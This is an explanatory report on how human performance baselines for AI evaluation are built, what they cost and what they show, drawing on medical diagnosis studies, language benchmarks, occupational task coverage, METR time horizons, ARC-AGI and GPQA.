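# Human performance baselines for AI evaluation: how they are made, what they cost and what they can show

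## What a human baseline is and why AI evaluations need one

A human baseline measures how a specified group of people performs on the same tasks given to an AI system. An AI system's score is hard to interpret without this comparison, since 60% may be a poor result on an easy test but a remarkable one on a hard test. Claims that a system is "better than experts" or "can do a week of human work" also depend on a human baseline. These baselines are slow and expensive to make, and nobody has made one for most kinds of work.

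Readers need to know a lot about how a comparison between AI and humans was made before they can interpret it, as an example from medicine shows. In 2025, Microsoft AI reported that its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, had solved up to 85.5% of a set of difficult medical cases, while practising physicians had solved about 20%. The system makes a language model play a panel of five doctors who argue over each case, ask questions and order tests. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) gives details that are important for interpreting these figures.

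The 21 physicians worked in the United States or Britain and had a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen were primary care doctors and four were hospital generalists. The cases came from a teaching series in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, whose editors choose them because they are hard and instructive. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that a family doctor would often refer such a patient to a specialist, and they ask whether the AI should be compared with one doctor or a whole hospital. No patient in the set was healthy, so the test could not measure how often the physicians or the AI systems would diagnose disease in a healthy person. The physicians attempted only the 56 newest cases, whereas the headline AI figures cover all 304. This difference probably does not favour the AI systems, since they tended to do better on the 56.

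Microsoft AI told the physicians not to use search engines, language models or any other outside source. The rule was reasonable because the published cases and their answers are online, but it left the physicians working from memory, which few doctors do when a patient puzzles them. The language model o3 marked the diagnoses against a rubric (a list of scoring criteria), and the best version of the system under test also used o3. This was less of a problem than it looks, because Microsoft's own physicians re-marked 56 diagnoses from the tested physicians and 56 from the system, and disagreed with o3 on only five. In four of those five, they thought o3 was too strict.

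In October 2026 the journal *Science* published a later version of the comparison. According to KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), a Reuters story, the system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians who could use textbooks and the internet. In the earlier comparison it was about four times as accurate as the physicians. Access to references may not explain the whole difference, since other things may have changed between the two studies. A hospital deciding what the tool is worth would still want the later figure, because its doctors can look things up.

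### Terms and quantities

A baseliner is a person whom evaluators recruit to attempt tasks so that they can record human performance. An attempt is one try at one task, by one person or in one AI run, whether or not it succeeds. The reference population is the group the baseline should represent. In the 2025 Microsoft study, 21 baseliners made 764 attempts, and the reference population was generalist physicians.

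Evaluations with other purposes need different populations. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) sets out a Google DeepMind plan for judging how close AI systems are to general intelligence. It proposes testing a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who would get the same instructions, answer format and tools as the AI. A system's score would be the percentage of that sample it outperforms. A system could outperform 99% of the sample at diagnosis and still do worse than every working doctor, so a claim that AI is "better than people" should specify which people.

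A baseline can record four different quantities:

- Score, meaning how much of the task people get right. Twelve licensed accountants averaged about 37% on four bookkeeping tasks in a study by Mercor, a company that builds tests for AI, which Barton (2026), in *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, describes.
- Time taken. Microsoft's physicians spent an average of 11.8 minutes on a case. Evaluators also use human time as a gauge of difficulty, and derive from it an AI system's time horizon, the human time of tasks at which they predict that it will succeed at a given rate, usually 50%.
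- Money cost. Barton put the accountants at $10.35 for each rubric criterion they met, using the median American accountant's wage, and the AI model Claude Opus 5 at $0.21.
- Preference between two pieces of work. An experienced editor might read two reports, one by a person and one by a model, without knowing which is which, and choose the better.

An AI system can beat the human baseline on one of these quantities and do worse on another. In the 2025 medical study, o3 alone, without the panel of simulated doctors, got 78.6% of cases right, far more than the physicians did. But it ordered so many tests that its average case cost $7,850, against $2,963 for the physicians. One version of MAI-DxO beat the physicians on both accuracy and cost, getting 79.9% of cases right at about $2,400 per case. A claim that an AI system "outperforms doctors" therefore needs to specify which quantity was compared.

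### Baselines for language tests before 2025

Language researchers commonly reported a human score beside the machine's. GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) was a set of nine English tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or whether two questions mean the same thing. Models improved on it so fast that Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, measured human performance to see how much room for improvement was left. They hired crowdworkers, people who do small paid jobs online, and gave them short instructions and 20 practice examples for each task. Workers who got at least 65% of the practice right could go on. Five workers labelled each of up to 500 test items per task, and their majority vote usually served as the human answer. Pay for the main work averaged $17 an hour. The workers scored 87.1 overall, and the best model at the time scored 83.9.

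Nangia and Bowman called their figure conservative, and their results support this. On the grammar task, the crowdworkers scored 66.4, while linguistics doctoral students in an earlier study scored 71.3. On the task of matching questions, models scored more than 12 points higher than the workers on one measure, but the models had trained on 364,000 labelled examples and the workers had seen 20. Some of the apparent human error also came from uncertainty about what the question-setters wanted. Nangia and Bowman found it hard to write short instructions that matched the official labels, and when they kept only the items on which all five workers agreed, the human score rose to 93.7 and the human lead over the model BERT grew from 6.6 points to 10.2.

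*SuperGLUE*, a harder successor, followed within months, in 2019. It collected some of its human scores using much the same method, with a training step, five workers per item and a majority vote, and paid the workers $23.75 an hour. It took the rest from earlier papers, including one from Nangia and Bowman.

The expert baseline for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects from school mathematics to professional law, was estimated without testing experts. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks et al., 2021), which introduced the test, used the 95th-percentile score of human candidates where the questions came from real examinations and an educated guess where no such score was available. The combined estimate was about 89.8%. Crowdworkers without special knowledge scored 34.5%. In December 2023 Google announced that its Gemini Ultra model was the first to outperform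 human experts on MMLU. The model scored 90.0%, about 0.2 points above the partly guessed expert baseline.

By then the human baseline had slid to 23rd place on the public ranking for GLUE, 8th on SuperGLUE's and 30th on that of SQuAD2.0, a test of reading comprehension built on Wikipedia. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, went back to see how researchers had arrived at the human scores on SuperGLUE and SQuAD. They found a good deal wrong:

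- People and systems had faced different test sets. Systems answered every SuperGLUE item, while people answered 300 of 1,400 on one task, 500 of 3,000 on another, and only 3% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions.
- Pay ran from $3.60 an hour to $23.75. For one reading task, on which the human error rate was 18.2%, nobody had disclosed it.
- Methods of scoring people varied. Most tasks used a majority vote, but one averaged individual scores, and the first version of SQuAD marked one worker's answer against the answers of the others, which probably understated human ability.
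- Some official answers were mistaken. One passage explains that shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, yet the answer key says it is bad to wash your hair with it.

These faults are not equally serious. A random sample of 100 items makes the human score imprecise, by about six points either way when the score is near 90%, but it doesn't favour either side. That margin is still larger than the best listed system's lead of 3.4 points on BoolQ. Low pay and bad answer keys are worse, because they tend to push the human score down. A system trained on thousands of items from the same source can learn the quirks of the labels, which a person new to the test has no chance to do. Declerck and colleagues concluded that the evidence did not support claims of superhuman ability, but that it did not show people to be better either.

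Leading models have now passed the overall human scores on all of those tests, so the argument over them is mostly of historical interest. Reporting of human baselines has improved less. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined the papers behind 101 tests in which a model answers questions about images. Fifty-two gave no human baseline, and more than a quarter gave a human score without the number of participants. Kang and colleagues then ran their own baseline on 960 questions from ten such tests, varying only how people saw the image, a detail most of the published reports leave out. When people glimpsed the image for 80 milliseconds and read the question afterwards, 13 of 20 models beat them. When people read the question first and looked for as long as they liked, 6 did.

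### Who uses baselines

Developers use human baselines to decide when a test is finished. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) write in *Position* that machine learning researchers conventionally treat a problem as solved once the best system, working alone, surpasses a human baseline. A baseline set too low therefore ends a line of work early. Developers can also use a baseline to find a system's weak points. The Google DeepMind plan is meant to do this by comparing a system with people on ten separate mental faculties, such as memory, attention and social cognition. Burnell and colleagues warn that such a profile is no substitute for testing a system in the setting where it is meant to be deployed.

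Safety evaluators instead have to decide whether a model is dangerous enough to need safeguards before release. Suppose a model answers half the questions on a test of laboratory troubleshooting relevant to biological weapons. That score is alarming if specialists answer only a third of the questions, but not if first-year students answer nearly all of them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, therefore asks developers to state how many people took part in a human baseline, what qualifications they had, how the developer recruited them and what resources they could use. It asks developers with no human baseline to explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible, and to give some other point of reference.

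Governments want to know which human abilities AI has overtaken, because law and policy often assume human limits. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and university colleagues compared AI with people at persuasion. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included professional canvassers and world championship debaters, some of whom could choose their issues, research them in advance and earn a £1,000 bonus. The AI systems were still reliably more persuasive. After coaching, the experts matched the AI only when it was limited to human typing speed and message length. This last result may be the most useful for anyone drafting rules on political messaging, because it suggests that the AI's advantage came from the speed and volume of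 its information.

Economists want to know which work AI will take over and which it will make more productive. A standard way to model this is to divide jobs into tasks and identify where machines can replace workers, so the cost and time of human work matter as much as the score. Kulveit and colleagues argue that tests comparing AI alone with people alone have a harmful side effect, because they steer developers towards replacing workers. They want more measurement of people and AI working together, but would still keep the solo comparison, which they think answers a different question.

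### Why good baselines are scarce

The most obvious obstacle to a human baseline is the cost of expert time. An evaluator can run a model on a fixed set of questions overnight, but a human study needs ethical approval, recruitment, scheduling and wages. The people whose performance matters most are also usually the busiest and best paid. This is one reason studies of professionals tend to be small. Microsoft's had 21 physicians, and Mercor's had 12 accountants.

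Work also varies so much that we may learn little about one task from a baseline for another, even within the same occupation. Mercor's accountants had to search a company's files for the right numbers, do the arithmetic and deliver a table. They had no colleagues to consult and no history with the company. The study did not test client communication or the ability to ask the right question, and Barton says the skills it did test are the ones AI models are best at. Mercor originally wrote the tasks to make AI models fail, with traps that compounded, so that one overlooked number could ruin a score. The task writers expected a junior accountant to average only 30%.

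Finally, a comparison between people and AI can go out of date within months, even if people's scores on the task hold for years. Eighteen months before Mercor published its results in October 2026, the best AI models scored below the accountants' average of 37%. In the published study, Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts and finished each in under ten minutes. Mercor had designed the study to measure how much AI assistance improves an accountant's work. Because the models scored perfectly by themselves, there was no room to measure an improvement, so Barton reported a comparison between AI and unassisted accountants instead.

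## Choosing tasks that stand for human work

A human baseline covers only the tasks that people attempted, but evaluators usually want to make a claim about a whole occupation or ability. Whether the baseline supports that claim depends on how they chose the tasks. For example, Mercor's accountants had a low average score, but that score is a poor measure of how well accountants do their ordinary work because the company wrote the tasks to make AI models fail.

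A different choice of tasks can reverse the ranking of AI systems. GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, and Mercor's extended version of it are both meant to represent the same 44 occupations. Of the five models at the top of Mercor's list of scores on both tests, Claude Fable 5 has the lowest score on the original, 78.6%, but the highest on the extension, 65.3%. Claude Opus 5 falls from 85.6% on the original to 62.9% on the extension, and Grok 4.6 from 86.0% to 61.8%. The new tasks may be harder, or some developers may have trained their models on work resembling the published tasks.

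Statisticians draw a sample from a list called a sampling frame. For an opinion poll, this might be the electoral register. AI evaluators have no such register of human work, so they use an official list of occupations, a list of mental abilities, or whatever tasks a computer can mark.

### Occupations, abilities and automatic marking

The usual list of occupations is O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that divides the workforce into 923 occupations and describes the tasks in each. The entry for lawyers has 22 tasks, including preparing legal documents and supervising legal assistants. An evaluator who draws from O*NET can say what share of an occupation a test covers and give more weight to tasks that take up more of the working week. But nobody can attempt a task like "supervise legal assistants" as written. Someone first has to invent the assistants, their mistakes and a standard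 for good supervision, and two people could write very different tests from the same entry.

O*NET also misses some of what workers do. Researchers on Stanford's TaskNet project interviewed 132 workers in six occupations and found 79 tasks with no counterpart in the database (Nordqvist, *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists*, 2026). The workers' accounts matched 75% of the tasks O*NET lists for those jobs (EconoTimes, *Worker Interviews Add 79 Tasks Missing From O*NET Database*, 2026). The other quarter may be obsolete or too rare to come up in interviews with about 22 people per occupation.

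Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind base their plan on psychology instead. It covers eight basic faculties, such as perception and reasoning, and two that combine them, problem solving and social cognition. They want several tasks for each faculty, in different formats, because a quirk of one format can raise or lower scores for both people and machines. The tasks should range from easy to very hard for people, since AI systems still fail some tasks that people find easy. Developers should not see the tasks in advance, and an outside party should check them.

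An advantage of this frame is that it doesn't depend on how employers divide up jobs today. Its weakness is that scores on a faculty are hard to connect to particular work. A high score on attention, for example, doesn't show whether a system can run a hospital ward, though Burnell and colleagues hypothesise that a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten faculties would fail at some things most people can do. They also find large gaps in the existing tests of attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking).

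Most AI benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare systems, are made of tasks that a computer can mark, such as programs that must pass automated checks and mathematics problems with a single numerical answer. Such tasks are cheap to run thousands of times, but nobody chose them to represent human work. *AI Agents for Human Work*, a project that matches benchmarks to occupations, points out that benchmarks for agents (AI systems that carry out work in many steps) concentrate on programming, while 92.4% of employment is in other fields. *Toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work* counts 8,622 test examples for computing and mathematical occupations, which employ 5.2 million Americans, and 676 for management, which employs 11 million. That is about 27 times as many examples per worker for computing and mathematics as for management.

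Using tasks that can be marked automatically also favours models in the comparison with people. Developers improve models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best where a computer can recognise success. A benchmark made of such tasks therefore draws heavily on the work that developers can most easily train models to do.

### Mercor's map of tests and occupations

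In October 2026 Mercor published an estimate of how much American work AI benchmarks cover. Mercor sells expert labour to AI developers, who use it to train and test their models, and says it pays experts $4 million a day. It therefore has a commercial interest in finding that benchmarks neglect most occupations. However, it explains its method in enough detail for readers to see where the result comes from.

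Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* covers 29 benchmarks. Each had to have at least 25 public tasks, except for Mercor's own APEX benchmarks, whose private tasks the company could read. Each also had to have the AI system do work instead of answering questions about it, and the work had to resemble something that businesses ask people to do. Mercor left out saturated benchmarks, on which the best systems score too high to be told apart. It also capped the number of benchmarks from any one family of jobs, because software engineering and research would otherwise have crowded out the rest.

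A language model then tagged every test item with all the O*NET tasks it seemed to match. Mercor checked the tags against those of human experts, but only for the APEX benchmarks. An O*NET task counts as covered if the model matched it to at least five test items. This rule stops a stray match or two from counting, but five items are still too few to measure performance on a task precisely, because one lucky answer moves a person's score by 20 percentage points.

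By this rule the 29 benchmarks cover 924 of O*NET's 18,797 tasks, or about 5%, and those tasks belong to 208 of the 923 occupations. The count of 208 is generous, because an occupation needs only one covered task to be included. O*NET lists about 20 tasks per occupation on average, and the 208 occupations have on average between four and five covered tasks. Mercor combined the map with another team's estimates of how long workers spend on each task, which also came from a language model, and concluded that 90% of American working hours go to tasks with little or no coverage.

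Coverage varies widely between families of jobs:

| Job family | Occupations with a covered task | All occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 29 | 36 |
| Law | 5 | 7 |
| Business and finance | 33 | 48 |
| Office and administration | 21 | 51 |
| Management | 21 | 56 |
| Science | 15 | 60 |
| Education and libraries | 9 | 62 |
| Doctors, nurses and other health practitioners | 12 | 89 |

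Twelve mostly professional and office-based families account for 193 of the 208 occupations with a covered task. The other ten families, which include construction, transport and food service, have 382 occupations, of which only 15 have a covered task. Six of these families have none. Much of the work in these ten families is physical, which an AI system at a computer cannot attempt. The gaps in office work are harder to justify. The benchmarks cover many of the lawyers' tasks that AI might plausibly do, but barely any of the similar tasks of legal secretaries and court clerks. Test makers seem to have gone to the largest labour markets first, since Mercor found that, among tasks exposed to AI, those in occupations with a larger total wage bill were more likely to have a test.

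The 5% figure is probably too low, because Mercor's list of benchmarks is incomplete, the caps hide some programming tests, and excluding saturated tests removes tasks that AI systems already do well. Mercor says it cannot easily tell how large the resulting bias is. But the map is too optimistic as a guide to human baselines, because it shows where tests for AI exist, and Mercor did not require that anyone had given those tests to people.

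### Time horizons in different fields

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). The horizon was based on about 170 tasks, all in software engineering or research. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025), METR examined whether other kinds of task would give similar results. It did almost no new testing and mainly used nine existing benchmarks for which it could find public scores for many AI systems and some evidence of how long the tasks take people. This limited the study to fields that other researchers had already measured.

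The calculation assumes that an AI system's chance of success falls smoothly as human time rises:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the chance that the system completes a task, t is the task's human time, h is the system's time horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%. Each doubling of t multiplies the odds of failure by e^β. On METR's own tasks β averaged about 0.6, so a system with a horizon of 100 minutes should complete about 35% of tasks that take people 200 minutes. METR added a correction for lucky guesses on multiple-choice tests. If only an overall score had been published for a benchmark, METR assumed that β was 0.6 and solved for h, which can produce a large error if h is far from the typical length of the benchmark's tasks.

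The human times were of very uneven quality:

| Benchmark | Tasks | How METR got the human times |
|---|---|---|
| METR's own suite | Software and research | Timed attempts by people; estimates for about 24 of 170 tasks that no baseliner had completed |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs to existing software | Annotators' estimates, collected by OpenAI, for an engineer who knows the code |
| OSWorld | Using a computer by looking at the screen | Lengths of human demonstrations, increased because people succeeded only 72% of the time |
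| WebArena | Using websites | Published recordings of people doing the tasks |
| Mock AIME | Competition mathematics | The exam's 180 minutes divided among 15 questions, assuming that the longest takes five times as long as the shortest |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | One METR researcher, Thomas Kwa, timing himself on sample questions |

The Mock AIME times also depend on whose ability they represent. METR adjusted them to match a contestant who gets about 10 of the 15 questions right, roughly one of the top 250 in the United States. It notes that the times would be shorter for the very best contestants, which would make an AI system's horizon look shorter even if it solved the same problems.

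On software, science questions and competition mathematics, the best systems had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, which were doubling every two to six months. On OSWorld and WebArena, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. Models have since gone well beyond these levels, but the gap still matters. Someone who knew only the software result at the time would have guessed that AI could handle an hour or more of ordinary computer use, when its horizon there was around a minute or two. Part of the difference may have had little to do with reasoning, since OSWorld's creators traced 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks. The horizon of Tesla's self-driving software, which METR assessed by a separate method, grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

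In some fields, human time hardly predicts whether an AI system will succeed. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating from that gradual decline would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes of video. METR rejected the figure, partly because a person with a video player can skip to the relevant moment and finish long before the video ends. Nor was price significantly related to the success of OpenAI's o1 model on SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs.

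A horizon from one field therefore cannot be applied to another. In the new field, the level and growth rate may both differ, and human time may not be a sensible scale of difficulty. METR adds that these benchmarks leave untested most of the key skills in management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

Evaluators can include tasks that can't be marked automatically if they pay people to judge the results. *Rising Tides* (April 2026) used realistic examples of tasks from a pool of more than 10,000 O*NET tasks that involve at least some text, and had people with experience of the relevant job score what AI models produced. This brings in work with no single right answer, across far more occupations than METR's suite. It still leaves out work that involves no text, and each example is one writer's version of an O*NET entry. The experienced workers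 also judged the AI's output rather than attempting the tasks themselves, so their scores can show that an answer would be acceptable at work but not how often a colleague would have done better.

### Clean and messy tasks

Two tasks in the same occupation that take people equally long can still differ in how much the test-taker has to work out before starting. A clean task comes with complete instructions, all the necessary materials and a definite standard of success. In a messy task, the instructions are incomplete, the records contradict each other, or nobody has mentioned the most important problem.

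Surge AI, which like Mercor supplies expert work to AI developers, built the benchmark *DAYJOB* (2026) to test messy tasks. In one tax task, a client called Anna moved out of her flat in August 2024 and asks whether selling it in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for tax. An AI agent correctly answered that either date would meet the residence requirement for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. But it didn't warn her that she would stop meeting the requirement around the end of August 2027, so she could lose the tax break if the sale were long delayed. If the task had been to state the last date on which Anna could sell and still qualify, it would have been clean, and the agent might well have got it right.

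Cleaning up a task makes it easier to use in a baseline. A person from outside the company can attempt it without weeks of background reading, two markers are more likely to agree on the score, and both people and AI systems get clear instructions about what the test requires. But cleaning also removes some of what employers pay experienced people for, such as noticing that a question is the wrong one. A person and an AI system might therefore score the same on the clean version and differ widely on the messy original.

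METR has begun to add less tidy work to its own tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises the results. Models kept improving exponentially on some tasks but did worse on those that needed judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff found none of them useful, and models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are only two tasks, both close to METR's work, so they are weak evidence about judgment in general. They do show that a model can have a long time horizon on software and still fail at other work that the same employer would give to the same people.

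### Benchmark results and real work at OpenAI

Tasks can also be drawn from the work that people already give to AI. OpenAI does this with the requests its researchers make to coding agents. In a November 2026 report, the company estimated how often its agents finished tasks without anyone stepping in. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The kind of work mattered at least as much as its length. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

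Naam, who writes a technology newsletter, compares figures like these with METR's scale in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026). He uses the 80% time horizon, which is how long humans take on tasks that AI systems complete successfully 80% of the time. For the same models, the horizon derived from benchmarks was 33 times OpenAI's internal one. For the most capable models as of September, he puts the benchmark horizon at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times his central estimate of OpenAI's internal horizon. That implies about 12 minutes for the internal horizon.

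Naam takes the gap as evidence that benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do at work. METR's account partly supports this. METR expects every benchmark to be easier than real tasks in the same field, because benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, so developers can train on similar ones. It did not know how large the difference was, or whether it was growing. Naam finds that it is growing, since OpenAI's internal horizon lengthened much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

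But the two horizons also measure different things. The 26.7-hour figure was converted into METR's units from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. METR did not measure it directly. Nobody timed people on OpenAI's tasks. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) explained that an AI classifier had judged success and that the company had sorted the tasks by estimated human time. If those estimates are too high or too low, the internal horizon will be too.

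Measuring at an 80% success rate also widens the gap. OpenAI's success rates fall only gently as tasks get longer, so they reach 80% only on very short tasks. METR's formula, fitted roughly to the two October figures, gives an internal horizon of about 16 minutes at 80% success but more than two hours at 50%. If METR's usual slope holds for the benchmark horizon, the gap shrinks from 133-fold at 80% to about 60-fold at 50%, which is still far too large for the threshold alone to explain.

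The tasks are also sampled differently. A benchmark's makers usually check that each task can be done, but a researcher may ask an agent for something impossible, which Naam lists among the objections he has received. Impossible requests lower the success rate at every task length and could keep it below 80% even for a very good system. Other features of OpenAI's data probably make the agents look better than they are. The company's September analysis left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which are likely to be the messier ones. Researchers also choose what to delegate, and high-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents produced. Those choices change over time, so OpenAI's figures don't distinguish better models from better decisions about what to give them.

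Both readings are probably partly right. Naam's comparison is good evidence against using a benchmark horizon to predict how long a job a manager can safely hand over, but much weaker evidence that METR's results are wrong for the tasks METR tested. To find out how much of the gap comes from the AI systems, researchers would have to attempt a random sample of OpenAI's delegated tasks under the same instructions. This would show how long people take on each task and how many tasks they fail.

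## Choosing which people to compare with

An AI model can outscore one group of people but not another. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, specialists averaged 65% and skilled people from outside the field averaged 34%, so a model that scored 50% would beat only the outsiders. Evaluators therefore have to choose a reference population before they recruit anyone. They must also decide whether the human score should represent the average person, one of the best, or everyone's successes combined.

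Readers can easily miss who was tested when several human scores appear together. *VISTA* (2026) presents an AI system that plays games and solves visual puzzles, and compares it with people from three earlier studies. One study tested members of the public playing unfamiliar games for the first time. Another used the median score of 106 people from Prolific, a website where researchers find paid participants. The third, which supplied the puzzles, tested 16 adults, who averaged 92.3% on the questions that *VISTA* used. They all had at least a bachelor's degree, so a more mixed group might have scored lower.

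### Adults in general

Google DeepMind's plan would compare AI with a representative sample of adults who have at least the equivalent of an American high-school degree. Burnell and colleagues want a broad sample because they are interested in the whole range of human ability. They limit it to adults with this much schooling because they also want to know how a system will perform in real situations, which often require knowledge that people fully develop only in adulthood and improve through formal education.

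The best argument for using a representative sample is that claims about general intelligence compare a system with people in general. If the baseliners were all students or programmers, we wouldn't know how much their performance differed from other people's. If a system scores below the median of a representative sample on attention, most adults with the sample's level of schooling are better at attention than the system.

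However, the schooling requirement makes the result depend on the country. It changes little where nearly everyone finishes upper secondary school, but where only a minority does, it selects a more educated group and makes AI systems look weaker.

A system that scored above the median on all ten faculties would be a better all-rounder than most of the people it was compared with, because few people are above the median on everything. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be. Human abilities tend to go together, so the real share would be higher, but still a minority. Burnell and colleagues say that such a system would match at least half of the sample, which is true but understates the result.

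The top of the range is harder to measure. In a sample of 1,000 people, only ten are above the 99th percentile. Burnell and colleagues considered requiring a system to match the best person in the sample, but noted that the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to quantify. They also accept that even a highly representative sample is unlikely to capture the full range of human ability.

### Paid members of the public

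The ARC Prize Foundation designs the ARC-AGI tests to be easy for people and hard for AI. In ARC-AGI-2, the test-taker sees a few coloured grids before and after a change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (*ARC-AGI-2*, 2025) tested 407 people between November 2024 and May 2025. The participants worked alone at computers in a conference room. They received $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session and another $5 for each task they solved.

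Participants had varied jobs and varied experience with mathematics, programming and puzzles. None of these factors was clearly and statistically significantly related to performance. Chollet and colleagues conclude that the puzzles test general problem-solving rather than specialist knowledge. Self-reported experience is a crude measure, so the study could have missed a weak relationship. Still, the result suggests that a different mix of occupations would not have changed the human score much.

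The way of counting did change the score. ARC Prize's public ranking listed people at 100% on ARC-AGI-2. This means that the foundation kept a task only if at least two people had solved all or part of it within two tries, not that any one person solved every task. Across the whole study, including tasks that the foundation later dropped, people solved 62% of the grids they attempted.

*ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a critique of the ranking, calculates the average participant's score on the 120 tasks used to rank AI systems. On average, about 4.8 of the nine or ten people who typically tried each task solved it, which gives a score of 53% or lower. This may understate what people can do. Participants had a fixed amount of time and earned money for each success, so they could earn more by skipping hard tasks, and any task they viewed for more than five seconds counted as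 an attempt.

In May 2025 the best AI models scored 3%, far below both the average participant's 53% and the listed human score of 100%. The choice between these baselines began to matter as AI scores rose. GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% in December 2025, level with the average participant but 47 points below the listed human score. Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 85% early in 2026, well above the average participant but still 15 points below the listed score.

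A rule that two people must succeed also lets in tasks that most people would fail. Suppose that ten people try each candidate task and that each has a chance p of solving it. The chance that at least two succeed is:

1 − (1 − p)^10 − 10p(1 − p)^9

A task that only one person in ten can solve passes 26% of the time, and a task that one in five can solve passes 62%. If test makers write many hard tasks and discard those that fail, some of the tasks they keep will have passed because two people who could solve them happened to try them.

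ARC-AGI-3 uses 135 small computer games in place of the grids. Players get no instructions and have to discover both the goal and the rules. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports tests of 486 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, with a hard limit of 30 minutes. The foundation kept a game only if at least two of the ten finished every level. It dropped the sessions of a few participants who rushed through the games with little effort.

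"Humans can solve 100%" therefore means the same as before. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people finished 145 of 342 plays (42%) across the 25 public games. All ten players finished the easiest game, but only two of 14 finished one of the hardest. The private games used to rank AI systems are harder for people too, so people's completion rate on them is probably lower.

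ARC Prize's human baseline for each level is the median number of moves among the people who completed it, so it leaves out everyone who failed. ARC Prize originally used the second-best player's number of moves, but found that this gave too much weight to luck. An AI system that needs the same number of moves as the baseline scores 100% for the level, and one that needs twice as many scores 25%, because the formula squares the ratio. momom2, in *momom2's shortform*, objects that this sets human performance at 100% without examining how the average person would score.

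The objection is right about the human figure, which describes a typical successful player rather than a typical player. It does less to explain the AI scores of March 2026, when the best model got 0.5%. The rules stopped a model once it had used five times the human number of moves, so each level it completed scored at least about 4%. A total of 0.5% therefore means that the model completed very few levels.

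Six months later the result had reversed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard set-up and 99.9% with OpenAI's own tools for managing memory. With those tools, it needed fewer moves than the median successful player on 96% of levels.

### Specialists and skilled outsiders

GPQA has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which experts wrote so that a web search would not reveal the answers. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes the two groups who attempted them. The specialists had or were studying for a doctorate in the relevant field. The outsiders were highly skilled but untrained in the subject, and spent more than 30 minutes on average with unrestricted access to the web.

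Each question has four options, so blind guessing gets 25%. Assuming people guessed whenever they didn't know the answer, the outsiders' 34% means they knew about 12% of the answers, and the specialists' 65% means they knew about 53%. The outsiders' general skill and half an hour of searching made up for very little of their missing training. An evaluator who wants to know whether AI gives outsiders access to specialist knowledge should compare it with the outsiders, but a claim that AI could replace a specialist's advice has to be tested against the specialists.

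Most AI developers now report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that specialists had answered correctly and most outsiders had got wrong. This selection raises the specialists' score and lowers the outsiders', so neither group's average on the full set applies to Diamond. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* nevertheless gives those averages, 65% and 34%, as the human scores on Diamond. labindex, a catalogue of AI tests, gives the specialists 81.3% on Diamond, but a new group of specialists would probably do worse, because GPQA's makers used the original group's answers to choose the questions.

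When GPQA came out in late 2023, GPT-4 scored 39% on Diamond, below either score for the specialists. In June 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 94.1%, so the choice between the two human scores no longer affects whether the model or the specialists score higher. There is little room left for improvement, because about 8% of the questions may be invalid.

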